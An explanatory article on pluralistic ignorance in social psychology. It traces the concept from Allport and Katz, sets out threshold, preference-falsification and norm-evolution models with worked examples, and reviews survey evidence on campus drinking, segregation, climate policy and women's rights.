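# Pluralistic Ignorance: How Misperceived Norms Sustain Behavior Most People Do Not Want

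## What pluralistic ignorance is

Pluralistic ignorance is a term from social psychology for a mistaken belief that members of a group share about one another. In the standard example, a lecturer finishes a hard passage and asks for questions. Nearly every student is lost, but nobody raises a hand because nobody wants to look stupid. Each student sees that no one else has raised a hand and concludes that the others have understood.

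The students share a confident but wrong belief about what the others in the room think. Pluralistic ignorance is the state in which most members of a group privately hold one view, believe that most of the others hold the opposite view, and act on that belief. A single student who misjudges the others is merely mistaken, which is why Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, a review of the field, insists that only groups can be pluralistically ignorant. His definition is looser than this one because it includes any systematic misestimate of peers' attitudes, feelings or private behavior, whether or not anyone acts on it. The claim that a misjudgment sustains an unwanted practice requires the stricter definition.

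### Where the term comes from

Floyd Allport, a significant figure in the founding of experimental social psychology in the United States (Faye, 2013, *A Problem of Cosmic Proportions*), described pluralistic ignorance before it had a name. In a 1924 textbook, he wrote of an "illusion of universality", reasoning that people need to know what their peers habitually feel and do but have to infer it from limited and possibly misleading information. He and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term in their 1931 book, *Students' Attitudes*, which reported on a long questionnaire about college life at Syracuse University. Students and faculty there had begun the project in the fall of 1925.

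Later writers retell that book's case about fraternities. In Miller's version, most White fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities but consistently voted to keep them out, because each believed his tolerance put him in the minority. The closing chapter of the 1931 book is more guarded. Katz and Allport report that no more than 5 percent of students were willing to admit Black students to "intimate social relationships". Students often explained exclusion by citing public opinion and their house's reputation, but Katz and Allport suspected that this was a rationalization that attributed the students' own prejudice to the group. Katz and Allport called their interpretation "still somewhat hypothetical". Both accounts can be true, since a student may claim to have no objection and still refuse to share a house with someone. But the case is weak evidence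 that only a false belief held back a tolerant majority.

The phrase also had a slightly different meaning in 1931. It appears in a passage about people who bolster their own attitude by assuming that most of their group shares it, which is easiest when nobody knows what the others really feel. In the classroom, students make the opposite mistake, each assuming that nobody else is confused. The now familiar meaning is clearer in a description that Katz published in 1938 with Richard Schanck, another of Allport's students: "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes".

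Schanck had by then done his own study, published in 1932, of a community whose members publicly kept religious rules that they privately broke. According to Miller, Schanck's explanation gave a significant role to one particularly vocal and devout member. Seven decades later, James Kitts found something similar in a vegetarian college dormitory. Residents misjudged one another's support for strict eating rules, and Kitts traced some of the error to one conspicuous vegan.

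### Attitudes, norms and reference groups

A private attitude, also called a first-order belief, is what a person says they think when the answer is anonymous, such as "I did not follow that" on an unsigned slip of paper. Anonymity helps but does not guarantee an accurate answer. Katz and Allport distinguished between being unwilling to tell the truth about a motive and not knowing the motive. But they found that careful wording led a surprising number of students to admit that they cheated.

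A perceived norm, or second-order belief, is what a person believes others in the group think or do, such as the student's conviction that everyone else followed the lecture.

A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Keeping quiet when the lecturer asks for questions is a descriptive norm. If classmates would think less of someone who asked a basic question, that would be an injunctive norm. People can be wrong about one and right about the other. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, make this point about campus drinking, where students overestimate how much their peers drink, although few expect to hear anyone say that regular binge drinking is good.

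The reference group is the particular set of others whose approval or example a person has in mind, such as neighbors, friends, colleagues, or the nation. It can change when a person moves. Ross and Wang mention rural Chinese women who thought divorce was rare and exotic until they came to a city and found it much more common. Careless handling of the reference group can also make a misperception appear where there may be none. In a 2019 poll reported by the science magazine Nautilus, 74 percent of Democrats said they would be comfortable with a female president, and 33 percent thought their neighbors felt the same way. Some of this gap is probably pluralistic ignorance, but a Democrat's neighbors are not all Democrats, so the two percentages describe different groups.

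### How the loop works

The loop starts when people have some reason to comply in public, which may have little to do with what the group thinks. They may fear looking foolish, or they may mistake a loud minority's strict view for the general one. Others see the compliance but not the reservations behind it, so they take it for approval or, in the classroom, for understanding. They then expect worse consequences for not complying, so more of them comply, including some who had been wavering. As a result, the next observer sees more uniform behavior than the last one did.

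People know that their own conduct is partly a front, yet they take other people's conduct at face value. Miller offers two explanations. The first is that people overestimate how much of their feeling shows, an error psychologists call the illusion of transparency. A student who feels confused assumes that he looks confused, sees no such look on the other faces, and infers that the others are following. The second is that people may recognize that they are all behaving identically and still explain the behavior differently, because they feel their own embarrassment directly and can only guess at anyone else's. Miller and Cathy McFarland found evidence for this second explanation in 1987. They studied participants who were confused by an assignment but did not go to the experimenter for help. Those who admitted that fear of embarrassment had stopped them thought the others had stayed away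 because they were not confused. The study tested only this inference, not whether it could sustain a norm for years.

Members of a large group can misjudge its views for a simpler reason, which is that they hear from an unrepresentative sample. The sociologist Robert Merton thought pluralistic ignorance typical of groups whose members can hardly observe one another, and studies of prisons fit his description. John Klofas and Hans Toch found in 1982 that the guards and prisoners with the most hardline views were the most likely to define themselves as spokesmen, which made each side look harsher to its own members than it was. In a 1972 study at Vassar College, students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and faculty were also the most vocal. In a classroom, by contrast, students can see everyone, but their classmates' behavior misleads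 them. Miller regards the large-group and face-to-face versions as different phenomena and doubts that a single theory will ever cover both.

They do reinforce each other, though. People who fall silent because a vocal minority has misled them add to the silence that everyone else sees. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process the spiral of silence, and it explains why getting to know more people may not correct the error. Once the majority acts like the minority that misled it, meeting more of its members only confirms the mistake.

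The loop can also end without anyone discovering that most members privately rejected the norm. People who keep up a practice long enough sometimes come to accept it, and once most members do, their belief that others accept it is accurate. A survey taken then would find no pluralistic ignorance, even if pluralistic ignorance had produced the norm.

### Related concepts

Preference falsification is publicly expressing a view that one does not privately hold, because of the expected social consequences. The term comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who used it in 1995 to explain why regimes such as those of communist Eastern Europe could seem secure and then fall within months. In his model, a speaker weighs reputational utility (the value of others' reactions) against expressive utility (the satisfaction of saying what one thinks). People can falsify their preferences without misjudging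 what others think. Subjects of a dictatorship may praise the ruler because the police are listening, even though they know their neighbors loathe him. Conversely, the silent student misjudges the whole class without saying anything false.

Ross and Wang want to distinguish pluralistic ignorance more sharply from preference falsification. On their account, preference falsifiers actively express contradictory preferences as they move between reference groups, and norms that rest on falsification tend to collapse suddenly. Many student drinkers, by contrast, have never formed a view on whether their peers ought to drink, and such habits change slowly. Ross and Wang therefore object to a common definition in which people comply with a norm but "privately reject it", because they think private rejection belongs to preference falsification. The objection is fair for students who have no view,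 but a practice can persist against most members' wishes only if those members privately reject it. Ross and Wang are arguing about how best to build models, and they present no new data.

The false consensus effect is the tendency to think that others are more like oneself than they are. It can occur together with pluralistic ignorance, though the two sound like opposites, because false consensus concerns the correlation between people's own views and their guesses about others, while pluralistic ignorance concerns the average guess. Suppose a club has 100 members, of whom 80 dislike its initiation ritual and 20 like it, and each member guesses how many dislike it. The 80 guess 40 on average, and the 20 guess 20. This is false consensus, because the members who dislike the ritual give higher guesses than those who like it. The average guess across the club is (80 × 40 + 20 × 20) / 100 =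 36, but the true figure is 80. The difference of 44 percentage points is the perception gap, the measured share who hold a view minus the share people guess hold it, and it indicates pluralistic ignorance.

People can also get stuck in behavior they don't want even when nobody misperceives what others want. When the front rows stand at a concert, everyone behind them has to stand to see. They might all prefer to sit, and all know it, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. Telling them that most people would rather sit doesn't help, because they already know that. They need a way to sit down together. Real cases often combine misperception with this kind of coordination problem. Miller imagines White parents in the 1950s learning that most other White parents, like them, found it acceptable for their children to play with Black children. He suggests the news might have changed little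 if they still expected a minority of neighbors to disapprove.

### What has to be shown

Pluralistic ignorance sustains a practice when most members of the group privately reject the practice, misjudge the others' views, and behave as they do because of that misjudgment. Each of these conditions needs separate evidence.

To establish private rejection, researchers need anonymous answers from the people who keep up the practice, preferably all of them. The Syracuse researchers questioned every member of the groups they studied, so they could compare what students said about the group with what its members said for themselves. To establish misjudgment, researchers can use the kind of comparison described in Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?*. They ask each person for their own view and their estimate of the group's, then compare the average estimate with the average view. The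 comparison is only as good as the match between the two questions, as the poll about neighbors shows. The size of the error also matters. If the club members had guessed 60 on average, they would have underestimated their numbers but still known that they were the majority.

Dependence is the hardest to establish, and researchers often leave it out. Miller observes that they typically assign pluralistic ignorance a role in some behavior without always supporting the claim, and that they rarely try to correct the misperception and then track both beliefs and behavior. A correlation between the belief and the behavior is not enough, because the behavior can produce the belief. A student who cheats may say that everyone cheats because the thought is comforting, which is the rationalization that Katz and Allport worried about. The better method is to change only the belief and see whether the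 behavior changes, as economists did in Saudi Arabia with husbands' beliefs about other men's support for women working outside the home.

The historical evidence is weaker. Katz and Schanck claimed in 1938 that American prohibition "collapsed like a punctured balloon" once polls revealed how little support it had, but this is a single national case with nothing to compare it to. Michael Wenzel's work on Australian taxpayers provides better evidence. The taxpayers believed that others cared less about honest reporting than they did, and tax documents showed that those whom Wenzel corrected later claimed fewer deductions than those he did not.

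People's beliefs about their peers can also influence one of their behaviors but not another. In a study published in 2005, Robert Chernoff and Gerald Davison corrected college students' beliefs about their peers' sexual risk-taking. Over the next six months, women reported fewer partners and men reported more condom use, but neither group reported more conversations with their partners about safe sex, although the students had set themselves that goal too.

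## Models of how a misperceived norm forms, lasts and collapses

A misperceived norm depends on many people reacting to one another at once, and the outcome is hard to predict by intuition. Since the 1970s, social scientists have modeled this process person by person. The simplest models leave out people's beliefs about one another's opinions and include only what people can see.

### Thresholds

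The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described people by their threshold, the share of a group that a person would have to see doing something before doing it too. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. In a riot, his main example, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so a cautious person joins only after many others have, while an instigator with a threshold of zero will break a window before anyone else does.

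Suppose ten people work in an office where the custom is to stay until seven, although they finish by six and would all rather go home. One of them will leave even if nobody else does. A second will leave once one colleague has gone, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who will leave only after the other nine. At six the first gets up, the second follows, and soon the office is empty. If the second person instead waits for two departures, the first still leaves at six, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to go, so nine people stay until seven. The average number of departures people wait for has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

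Granovetter worked through this example with 100 people in a square and concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A visitor to the second office would see one person who dislikes long hours and nine who apparently don't mind them. In general, let F(r) be the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below r. If a share r has joined, F(r) will have joined at the next step, and the process stops where F(r) = r. The second office stops at one in ten because only one person in ten has a threshold of one person or fewer.

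The nine who stay, like the concert audience, may know what the others want. The case involves pluralistic ignorance if their thresholds are high because each wrongly thinks the others approve of staying. Granovetter took thresholds as given and did not explain how people come to have them.

The two offices differ so abruptly partly because the model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) first simulated groups of 100 with exact thresholds, averaging 25 percent and spread so that outcomes were as unpredictable as possible. About a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When each person had a small chance of deviating from their threshold, the cascades reached everyone within about 25 rounds. In groups of ten, randomness helped much less. The share who joined still varied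 between groups with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 with exact thresholds. One person's caution can therefore plausibly keep an office or a committee from changing, but a large society that stays stuck for decades probably faces a bigger obstacle than the lack of one person with the right threshold. Macy and Evtushenko also found that random behavior could sometimes start a cascade in groups with too few instigators.

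### Private and public preferences

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gave a reason why people have thresholds. In his model, a government and an opposition compete for support, and each citizen weighs reputation against integrity when choosing which side to back in public. Reputation improves with the number of people already on the chosen side, and integrity suffers as the gap between a citizen's public and private views widens. Citizens ignore the effect of their choice on who governs because one person's choice has so little influence.

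Someone who dislikes the government will therefore support it in public while the opposition looks small and desert it once the opposition looks large enough. The more they dislike it, the lower this threshold is. Because people have such thresholds, a small shock can set off a run of desertions from a government that had seemed secure. Kuran's main case was Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy ended. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was organizing the opposition from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran later made the same argument about the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, adding that people who hid their dislike of their governments had misled themselves as well as everyone else about the chances of an uprising.

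That addition brings his account closer to pluralistic ignorance. But Kuran chose revolutions that had taken people by surprise, so his cases cannot show how many governments survive despite widespread hidden dislike. *When do institutions suddenly collapse* also describes his model as incompletely specified, and elaborates it to make a computer simulation possible.

### Enforcing a norm one doubts

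Kuran's citizens need only pretend to agree with a norm, but in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, a 2005 model by Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy, people also enforce a norm they doubt. A few true believers support the norm and the great majority privately oppose it. Each person decides whether to comply and whether to press others to comply. A doubter may do both to look sincere, because someone who merely complies might be doing so under pressure. Observers cannot tell this false enforcer from a believer, so each new enforcer adds to the pressure on others to comply and to enforce the norm themselves.

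Centola, Willer and Macy found that an unpopular norm could spread this way when people responded only to their immediate neighbors, but not when everyone was connected to everyone else. An example with ten believers among 1,000 people suggests why. If everyone watches everyone, only about 1 percent of the people a doubter watches enforce the norm, and he can ignore them. If each person watches only eight neighbors, a doubter who lives beside one believer sees one in eight enforcing it. If that is enough to make him comply and enforce the norm too, his own neighbors face more pressure than before, and the norm can spread without ever being popular. Connections between distant people made such cascades less likely, probably because a friend from somewhere the norm has not reached lowers the share of a person's contacts who enforce it.

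Merdes (2017), in *Growing Unpopular Norms*, objected that false enforcement is a very specific mechanism and hard to detect in the field. He found no evidence of it in the studies he reviewed, on subjects such as student drinking and prison guards. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy had produced false enforcement in the laboratory by 2009, but that does not show that it explains behavior in dormitories or prisons.

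A group can also arrive at an unwanted norm without believers or enforcement. In a model by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, which Merdes reviews, some people act first and follow their own preferences, while the rest copy whatever most of the first movers did. Suppose, as an illustration, that 70 percent of a large group privately dislike a practice and three people act first. The chance that at least two of the three come from the 30 percent who like it is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22 percent. Everyone who copies will then adopt a practice that most of them dislike. With five first movers, the chance falls to about 16 percent. In this model, bad luck at the start can be enough to produce an unwanted norm, but it becomes less likely as more people act on their own views.

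### An equation for speaking out, hiding and keeping quiet

In the models so far, people's private views never change. The models also have no separate variable for what people believe about others' views, as distinct from what they see others do. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, let actions, private attitudes and perceived norms all change together. They imagine a population choosing between an old norm and a new one. Each person picks the public action with the highest utility u, where

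u = bx − c|x| + k1·y·x + k2·ỹ·x

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the public action: +1 for backing the new norm, −1 for backing the old one and 0 for keeping quiet.
- y is the private attitude, from −1 (entirely for the old norm) to +1 (entirely for the new one).
- ỹ, read "y-tilde", is the perceived norm, meaning the average attitude that the person believes the population holds, on the same scale.
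- b is the material or social benefit of backing the new norm. Someone who backs the old norm loses the same amount.
- c is the cost of taking either side in public.
- k1 is the weight a person puts on acting in line with their own attitude.
- k2 is the weight they put on acting in line with what they think others believe.

Keeping quiet always gives a utility of zero, so a person takes a public stand only if doing so gives more than zero. The sum b + k1·y + k2·ỹ is the pull toward the new norm. A person backs the new norm if the pull is greater than c, backs the old norm if it is below −c, and otherwise says nothing.

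The table gives the utility of each action for someone who moderately favors change (y = 0.6), both when they believe others oppose it and when they believe others favor it. The example assumes that the new norm brings no benefit (b = 0), taking a stand costs c = 0.2, and other people's views count twice as much as one's own (k1 = 0.5, k2 = 1).

| Public action | Believes others oppose change (ỹ = −0.6) | Believes others favor change (ỹ = +0.6) |
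|---|---|---|
| Back the new norm (x = +1) | −0.2 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.5 | −0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.7 |
| Keep quiet (x = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Back the old norm (x = −1) | −0.2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.1 | −0.2 − 0.3 − 0.6 = −1.1 |

In the first column the person publicly backs a norm they reject, and in the second they openly dissent. Their attitude, the cost and the weights are the same in both, so the difference comes only from their belief about others. By the same calculation, this person keeps quiet when ỹ is between −0.5 and −0.1. A slightly mistaken belief may therefore silence someone, while a badly mistaken one would lead them to publicly support the old norm.

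After everyone has acted, attitudes and perceived norms change according to two rules, in which a prime marks the new value:

y′ = y + α1(x − y) + β1|x̄|(x̄ − y) + γ1·b

ỹ′ = ỹ + α2(y − ỹ) + β2(x̄ − ỹ) + γ2·b

Here x̄ is the average of the visible actions, which leaves out everyone who stays quiet. If p is the share of people backing the new norm and q the share backing the old one, x̄ = (p − q)/(p + q). The first rule moves a person's attitude toward their own action, at a rate α1, because people tend to align their opinions with what they do. It also moves the attitude toward the visible average, at a rate β1, and this pull is stronger when the average is more one-sided. The second rule moves the perceived norm toward the person's own attitude, at a rate α2, because people assume that others are somewhat like themselves, and toward the visible average, at a rate β2. The benefit b pushes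 the attitude and the perceived norm toward the new norm, at rates γ1 and γ2.

Suppose the four α and β rates are all 0.1, the visible average is −0.5, and the person in the table begins by backing the old norm. After one round, their attitude drops from 0.6 to about 0.39, and their perceived norm rises from −0.6 to −0.47. They still back the old norm in the next round, and if the visible average stays the same, their attitude falls to about 0.2. The misperception is shrinking in large part because the person is coming to accept the norm they were pretending to hold.

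### What silence does to the visible average

A visible average of −0.5 can come from a population that mostly wants change. Suppose that 80 of 100 people privately favor change, scored as +1, and 20 favor the old norm, scored as −1. The true average is (80 − 20)/100 = +0.6. Of the 80, 60 keep quiet, 10 speak up for change, and 10 publicly back the old norm. The other 20 sincerely defend the old norm in public. An observer sees 10 people for change and 30 against it, so the visible average is (10 − 30)/40 = −0.5.

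The ten who misrepresent themselves cause only part of this error. If they had kept quiet too, the visible average would have been (10 − 20)/30, or about −0.33, which still has the wrong sign. Silence distorts the average here because only one side is silent. If only one person in eight on each side had spoken, and spoken honestly, the visible average would have matched the private one.

Suppose a person from the table takes the visible average at face value, so that ỹ = −0.5. Keeping quiet and backing the old norm are then equally attractive to them, and speaking out is worse than either. The silent 60 would have no reason to speak out, and the visible average would stay the same. The ten who do speak out must care less about other people's views or think others support the old norm less than the visible average suggests.

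Gavrilets and colleagues assume that observers ignore silent people, which will not hold everywhere. In a classroom, students take silence to mean that the others understood. If observers in the example counted all 60 silent people as defenders of the old norm, they would see ten against 90, an average of −0.8. *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Lütz and Wardil, 2024) models this kind of silence. Everyone in a group of 20 starts out inactive, and each person in turn either shows their own inclination or copies the others. A copier's chance of acting depends on how many people have already acted and how much influence early movers have. After one person has acted, the chance that the next copier acts is 5 percent if early movers have no special influence, and about 74 percent if their influence is set to 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

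In Lütz and Wardil's simulations, misperception lasted only when copying was not too frequent and early movers had a lot of influence. With too much copying, it ended in an unwelcome way, because hardly anyone revealed an inclination to speak, people came to prefer the silence they were imitating, and eventually nobody privately wanted to speak. Lütz and Wardil classify everyone inclined to speak as pluralistically ignorant, because the group's initial silence contradicts that inclination. This includes people who go on to speak up, so their figures overstate how often people act on the mistaken belief. The result under heavy copying does not depend on that measure.

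### Strict and permissive cultures

Gelfand and other psychologists distinguish tight cultures, which have strict norms and tolerate little deviation, from loose cultures, which are more permissive. Gavrilets and colleagues represent the difference with a tightness setting that changes the weights and rates in the model. In tight cultures, people put more weight on what others think (a larger k2) and less on their own attitude (a smaller k1). They also learn less from what they see, on the reasoning that behavior under pressure is a poor guide to opinion. In loose cultures these settings are reversed, and the benefit of a new norm changes people's own attitudes faster than their beliefs about others.

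In the simulations, perceived norms start out matching private attitudes on average. The new norm then brings a benefit, and private attitudes begin to change. Others can't see that a person's attitude has changed until that person's behavior does, and the first few people to change their behavior hardly affect the average. Perceived norms therefore lag behind attitudes, and a perception gap opens even among people who all speak honestly. The gap closes as more people switch. Merdes cites a real case of this lag from Jacob and Michal Shamir's study of Israel before the 1992 election. Private opinion had grown more favorable to returning territory, but Israelis' impression of public opinion had barely changed.

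Gavrilets and colleagues predict that misperception peaks early and high in loose cultures but soon passes, while in tight cultures it has a lower peak and lasts much longer. A beneficial new norm eventually spreads further in tight cultures, because people in loose cultures who strongly believe in the old norm do not give way to pressure. A new norm that brings no benefit spreads further in loose cultures. Either kind of culture can keep the old norm indefinitely, tight cultures through conformity and loose ones through conviction. Gavrilets and colleagues note that this can happen because people in the model must choose between distinct actions. In versions where people can adjust their behavior by small degrees, the population always drifts to the more beneficial norm.

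In the main simulations, both the perception gap and preference falsification disappear at equilibrium, even where the old norm survives. In a simplified version where private attitudes never change, however, the gap persists and is larger in tight cultures. Local misperceptions can also persist in a network where people see only those near them. Whether pluralistic ignorance is temporary or permanent therefore depends on the modelers' assumptions, including how much private attitudes can change.

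How long 500 rounds take depends on the subject. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that they might correspond to 50 to 100 days for recycling, which people may have the chance to do five or ten times a day. For abortion, an issue that politically engaged people might come across weekly or monthly, they could take 10 to 40 years.

The researchers chose the settings behind these predictions on theoretical grounds and did not estimate them from data. They point to a 55-country study in which misperceptions about climate attitudes were larger in looser countries, and suggest that it surveyed those countries when misperception was near its peak. They could have explained the opposite finding just as easily, by supposing that misperception was past its peak in loose countries and still at its peak in tight ones. Only repeated surveys in the same countries could test the prediction. The measured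 gap is also broader than pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, because it includes cases where people underestimate the size of a majority but know that it is one.

The practical advice is similarly tentative. Gavrilets and colleagues recommend advertising the benefits of a new norm and publishing accurate polls in loose cultures, and lowering the cost of speaking in tight ones, for instance through anonymity or legal protection. But in their equation, c is the cost of speaking for either side. If the person in the table perceives a norm of −0.4, they keep quiet when c is 0.2 but praise the old norm when c is 0.05, because a lower c also makes it easier to hide their real view. Legal protection for dissenters would have the intended effect because it lowers the cost for only one side. Anonymity might work differently, by reducing the weight a speaker puts on what others think.

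### Whom people see

Gavrilets and colleagues deliberately leave out biased sampling. In their main simulations everyone sees the same average, whereas real people see their friends, colleagues and whoever appears in their news. Those people can be unrepresentative even when all of them say what they really think.

One source of bias is the friendship paradox: on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. Popular people appear on many friendship lists and unpopular people on few, so anyone who samples opinion by looking at friends will see too many popular people. This biases their estimates if popular people think or act differently from everyone else, a case the economist Matthew Jackson analyzed in a 2019 paper. People who get more out of a social activity such as drinking at parties tend to have more friends and do more of it, so everyone else overestimates how common it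 is. If people also want to match those around them, the overestimate makes them do more of it too.

An extreme form is the "majority illusion", which Kristina Lerman and colleagues described in 2016, where a view held by a minority of a population looks to many of its members like the majority view. Suppose that in a group of ten, two popular people defend an old norm and the other eight favor change. Each of the eight is friends with both popular people and one of the others. Two of their three friends defend the norm, so a view held by 20 percent of the group looks to these eight like the view of two-thirds. Lerman and colleagues found that the effect is stronger where some people have far more connections than others and where well-connected people are mostly linked to poorly connected ones. Whether people treat their friends as a sample of the whole population can't be settled by arithmetic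 and has to be tested in experiments.

A second source of bias is homophily, the tendency of like-minded people to associate with one another. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, tested how much it could account for. They tried to reproduce a survey result in which 67 percent of Americans supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, while the average estimate of that support was 37 percent. In their simulation, people estimated national support from their own view and their contacts' views, and the researchers varied how strongly supporters and opponents each tended to associate with people who shared their view.

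But homophily pushes the two sides' estimates in opposite directions. In one of their two models, the chance that two people are connected depends only on which sides they are on. Suppose two-thirds of the population support the tax, and the chance of a connection is 0.6 between people on the same side and 0.3 between people on opposite sides. Supporters then see 80 percent support around them and opponents see 50 percent. The average estimate is 70 percent, slightly above the true share. To get an average of 40 percent, one can set the chance of a connection at 0.9 between two opponents and 0.1 between two supporters, and keep it at 0.3 between the two sides. Supporters would then have to seek out people who disagree with them.

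Landgren and colleagues consider that implausible. Average gaps of 25 to 30 points, roughly those in the survey, appeared in only about 6 percent of the combinations of settings they tried in one model and about 3 percent in the other. Because the researchers chose which settings to try, these percentages are not the probability that homophily is the explanation. The qualitative result is stronger. Homophily alone cannot make supporters underestimate their own numbers unless they mix disproportionately with opponents, but supporters in the survey did underestimate them.

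Two additions improved the model's fit. In the first, people start by assuming that opinion is evenly divided and move only part of the way toward what they see. Both sides can then underestimate support, although average gaps above 20 points still required supporters who preferred opponents' company. The second swaps the network positions of the best-connected supporters and the least-connected opponents, to represent media that give opponents extra prominence. With equal homophily on both sides, swapping fewer than 10 percent of positions produced a realistic pattern by combining homophily with the majority illusion. But Landgren and colleagues point out that a recent study of American television found no clear overall tilt against climate policy, so the second addition may not describe the actual media.

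### What a model can settle

Models can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome, and under what conditions. In simulations, Centola, Willer and Macy showed that a handful of believers could impose a norm on a large majority without outside power, which had been open to doubt, but only in networks where people respond to their neighbors. Landgren and colleagues instead started with an explanation that already seemed plausible and worked out what it would require.

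Models cannot be used to estimate how common pluralistic ignorance is, because how often it appears in simulations depends on the settings the modelers choose. Granovetter's original article contained no empirical tests, and Gavrilets and colleagues state that no data underlie their work. Fitting a known perception gap is also weak evidence for any one model, since one-sided silence, false enforcement, unlucky first movers, slow updating and biased sampling can all produce a gap. Landgren and colleagues warn against using evidence of misperception to justify a model's inaccurate starting beliefs and then counting that misperception as something the model explains.

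The mechanisms differ in what other evidence researchers should find. If one-sided silence is responsible, people who hold the majority view should speak less often than those who hold the minority view. If sampling is responsible, people's estimates of what others think should resemble the opinions of their own contacts, even when those contacts speak freely. False enforcement requires that some people who punish rule-breakers say privately that they dislike the rule.

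## Surveys that compare private views with guesses about others

Comparing people's own views with their guesses about others can show whether they misperceive what others think, but it cannot distinguish between the mechanisms in the models. The best-known studies of this kind are about student drinking.

### Drinking at Princeton

*Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (Prentice and Miller, 1993) reports four studies of Princeton University students. The first asked undergraduates from all four years how comfortable they and the average student felt with students' drinking habits. On an 11-point scale, they rated their own comfort at about 5.3 and the average student's at about 7. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with one another. This second error matters because a student who is uncomfortable with heavy drinking has less hope of finding others who feel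 the same way if nearly everyone else seems at ease with it.

Students may misjudge people they hardly know, so in their second study Prentice and Miller also asked about friends. Students still rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking than they thought their friends were. This fits the face-to-face version of pluralistic ignorance, since friends watch one another drink and seldom hear one another's misgivings. But it also fits the false uniqueness effect, a more ordinary tendency to think oneself more sensible than other people.

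In the third study, Prentice and Miller followed students' attitudes over a semester. Men's own attitudes moved toward the position they mistakenly attributed to the average student, but women's attitudes did not change.

The fourth study dealt with the university's ban on beer kegs. Students who believed that their view of the ban differed from the average student's were less willing to do anything about it. They also scored higher on measures of alienation from campus life, although the difference they perceived was imaginary.

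A 1986 study by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz measured how many students held each view of drinking, which an average rating does not show. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) gives its main results. Students read five statements about drinking and chose the one closest to their own view and the one closest to the general campus attitude. Almost two-thirds chose for themselves the moderate statement that getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 percent chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but more than 60 percent thought one of those two described the campus. Most students were therefore wrong about which view the majority held, not just about how large the majority was.

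Students elsewhere make similar errors about how much their peers drink. Perkins, Haines and Rice (2005) examined these beliefs nationwide in *Misperceiving the College Drinking Norm and Related Problems*. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* (2005), the research covered more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges and universities, and in most cases actual drinking was far lower than most students thought. Michael Haines told the newspaper that students base their assumptions on the few drinkers who are most visible. Comparing drinking habits with guesses cannot test this biased-sampling explanation.

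### Segregation

Sociologists have used this kind of comparison to study race. In 1975, Hubert O'Gorman analyzed survey data and found that white Americans overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation. Sniderman and Tetlock (1986), in *Symbolic Racism*, wrote that only a minority of Americans favored strict segregation, but that people exaggerated the size of this minority, "often by a factor of two or more".

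Sniderman and Tetlock also found that tolerant people underestimated how many others agreed with them, while intolerant people overestimated it. Members of the club with the unpopular initiation ritual made the same two errors, which combine false consensus with pluralistic ignorance.

In *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, Miller treats this work as an early demonstration that people's beliefs about what their society thinks lag behind its members' actual views. On this account, white Americans who had stopped supporting segregation went along with it because they thought most other white people still wanted it. But people can overestimate the size of a minority and still know it is a minority. If 15 percent of people had favored strict segregation and everyone had guessed 30 percent, they would all have known that most people did not favor it. They might still have gone along with it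 because they feared the 30 percent, but that would be a different explanation.

### Climate, women's rights and diversity

Peter Andre and colleagues used the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022 to survey nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Interviewers asked respondents whether they would be willing to give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then how many of 100 other respondents in the same country would be willing to give at least that much. Worldwide, 69 percent said they would give, and the average guess was 43 percent. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 60,230 respondents in 55 of these countries and found that people underestimated their compatriots' willingness in every one. The average gap was 28 percentage points. It was 11 points in the United Kingdom and 43 in Bosnia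 and Herzegovina.

In the United States, Gregg Sparkman and colleagues surveyed 6,119 people for a study published in 2022. Landgren and colleagues tried to reproduce its carbon tax result in their simulations. The pattern was similar for three other climate policies and for the share of Americans who worry about climate change. Between 80 and 90 percent of respondents underestimated support for the policies. The average gap between estimated and actual support was more than 20 points in every demographic group that Sparkman and colleagues examined, including Democrats, and 25 to 40 points among Republicans and regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative television channel.

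Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues compared people's own views on women's rights with their guesses about others' views in 60 countries. Most people supported basic rights, such as the freedom to work outside the home, and underestimated how many others did too. But according to a summary by Gavrilets and colleagues, people underestimated support for affirmative action (priority for women in hiring for leadership positions) in countries where most approved of it and overestimated it in countries where only a minority did.

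A Swiss study that Miller describes found pluralistic ignorance about parenting by female couples, a new controversy, but not about working mothers, an old one. The difference fits the lag between attitudes and perceived norms in Gavrilets and colleagues' model, although two issues are too few to establish a trend.

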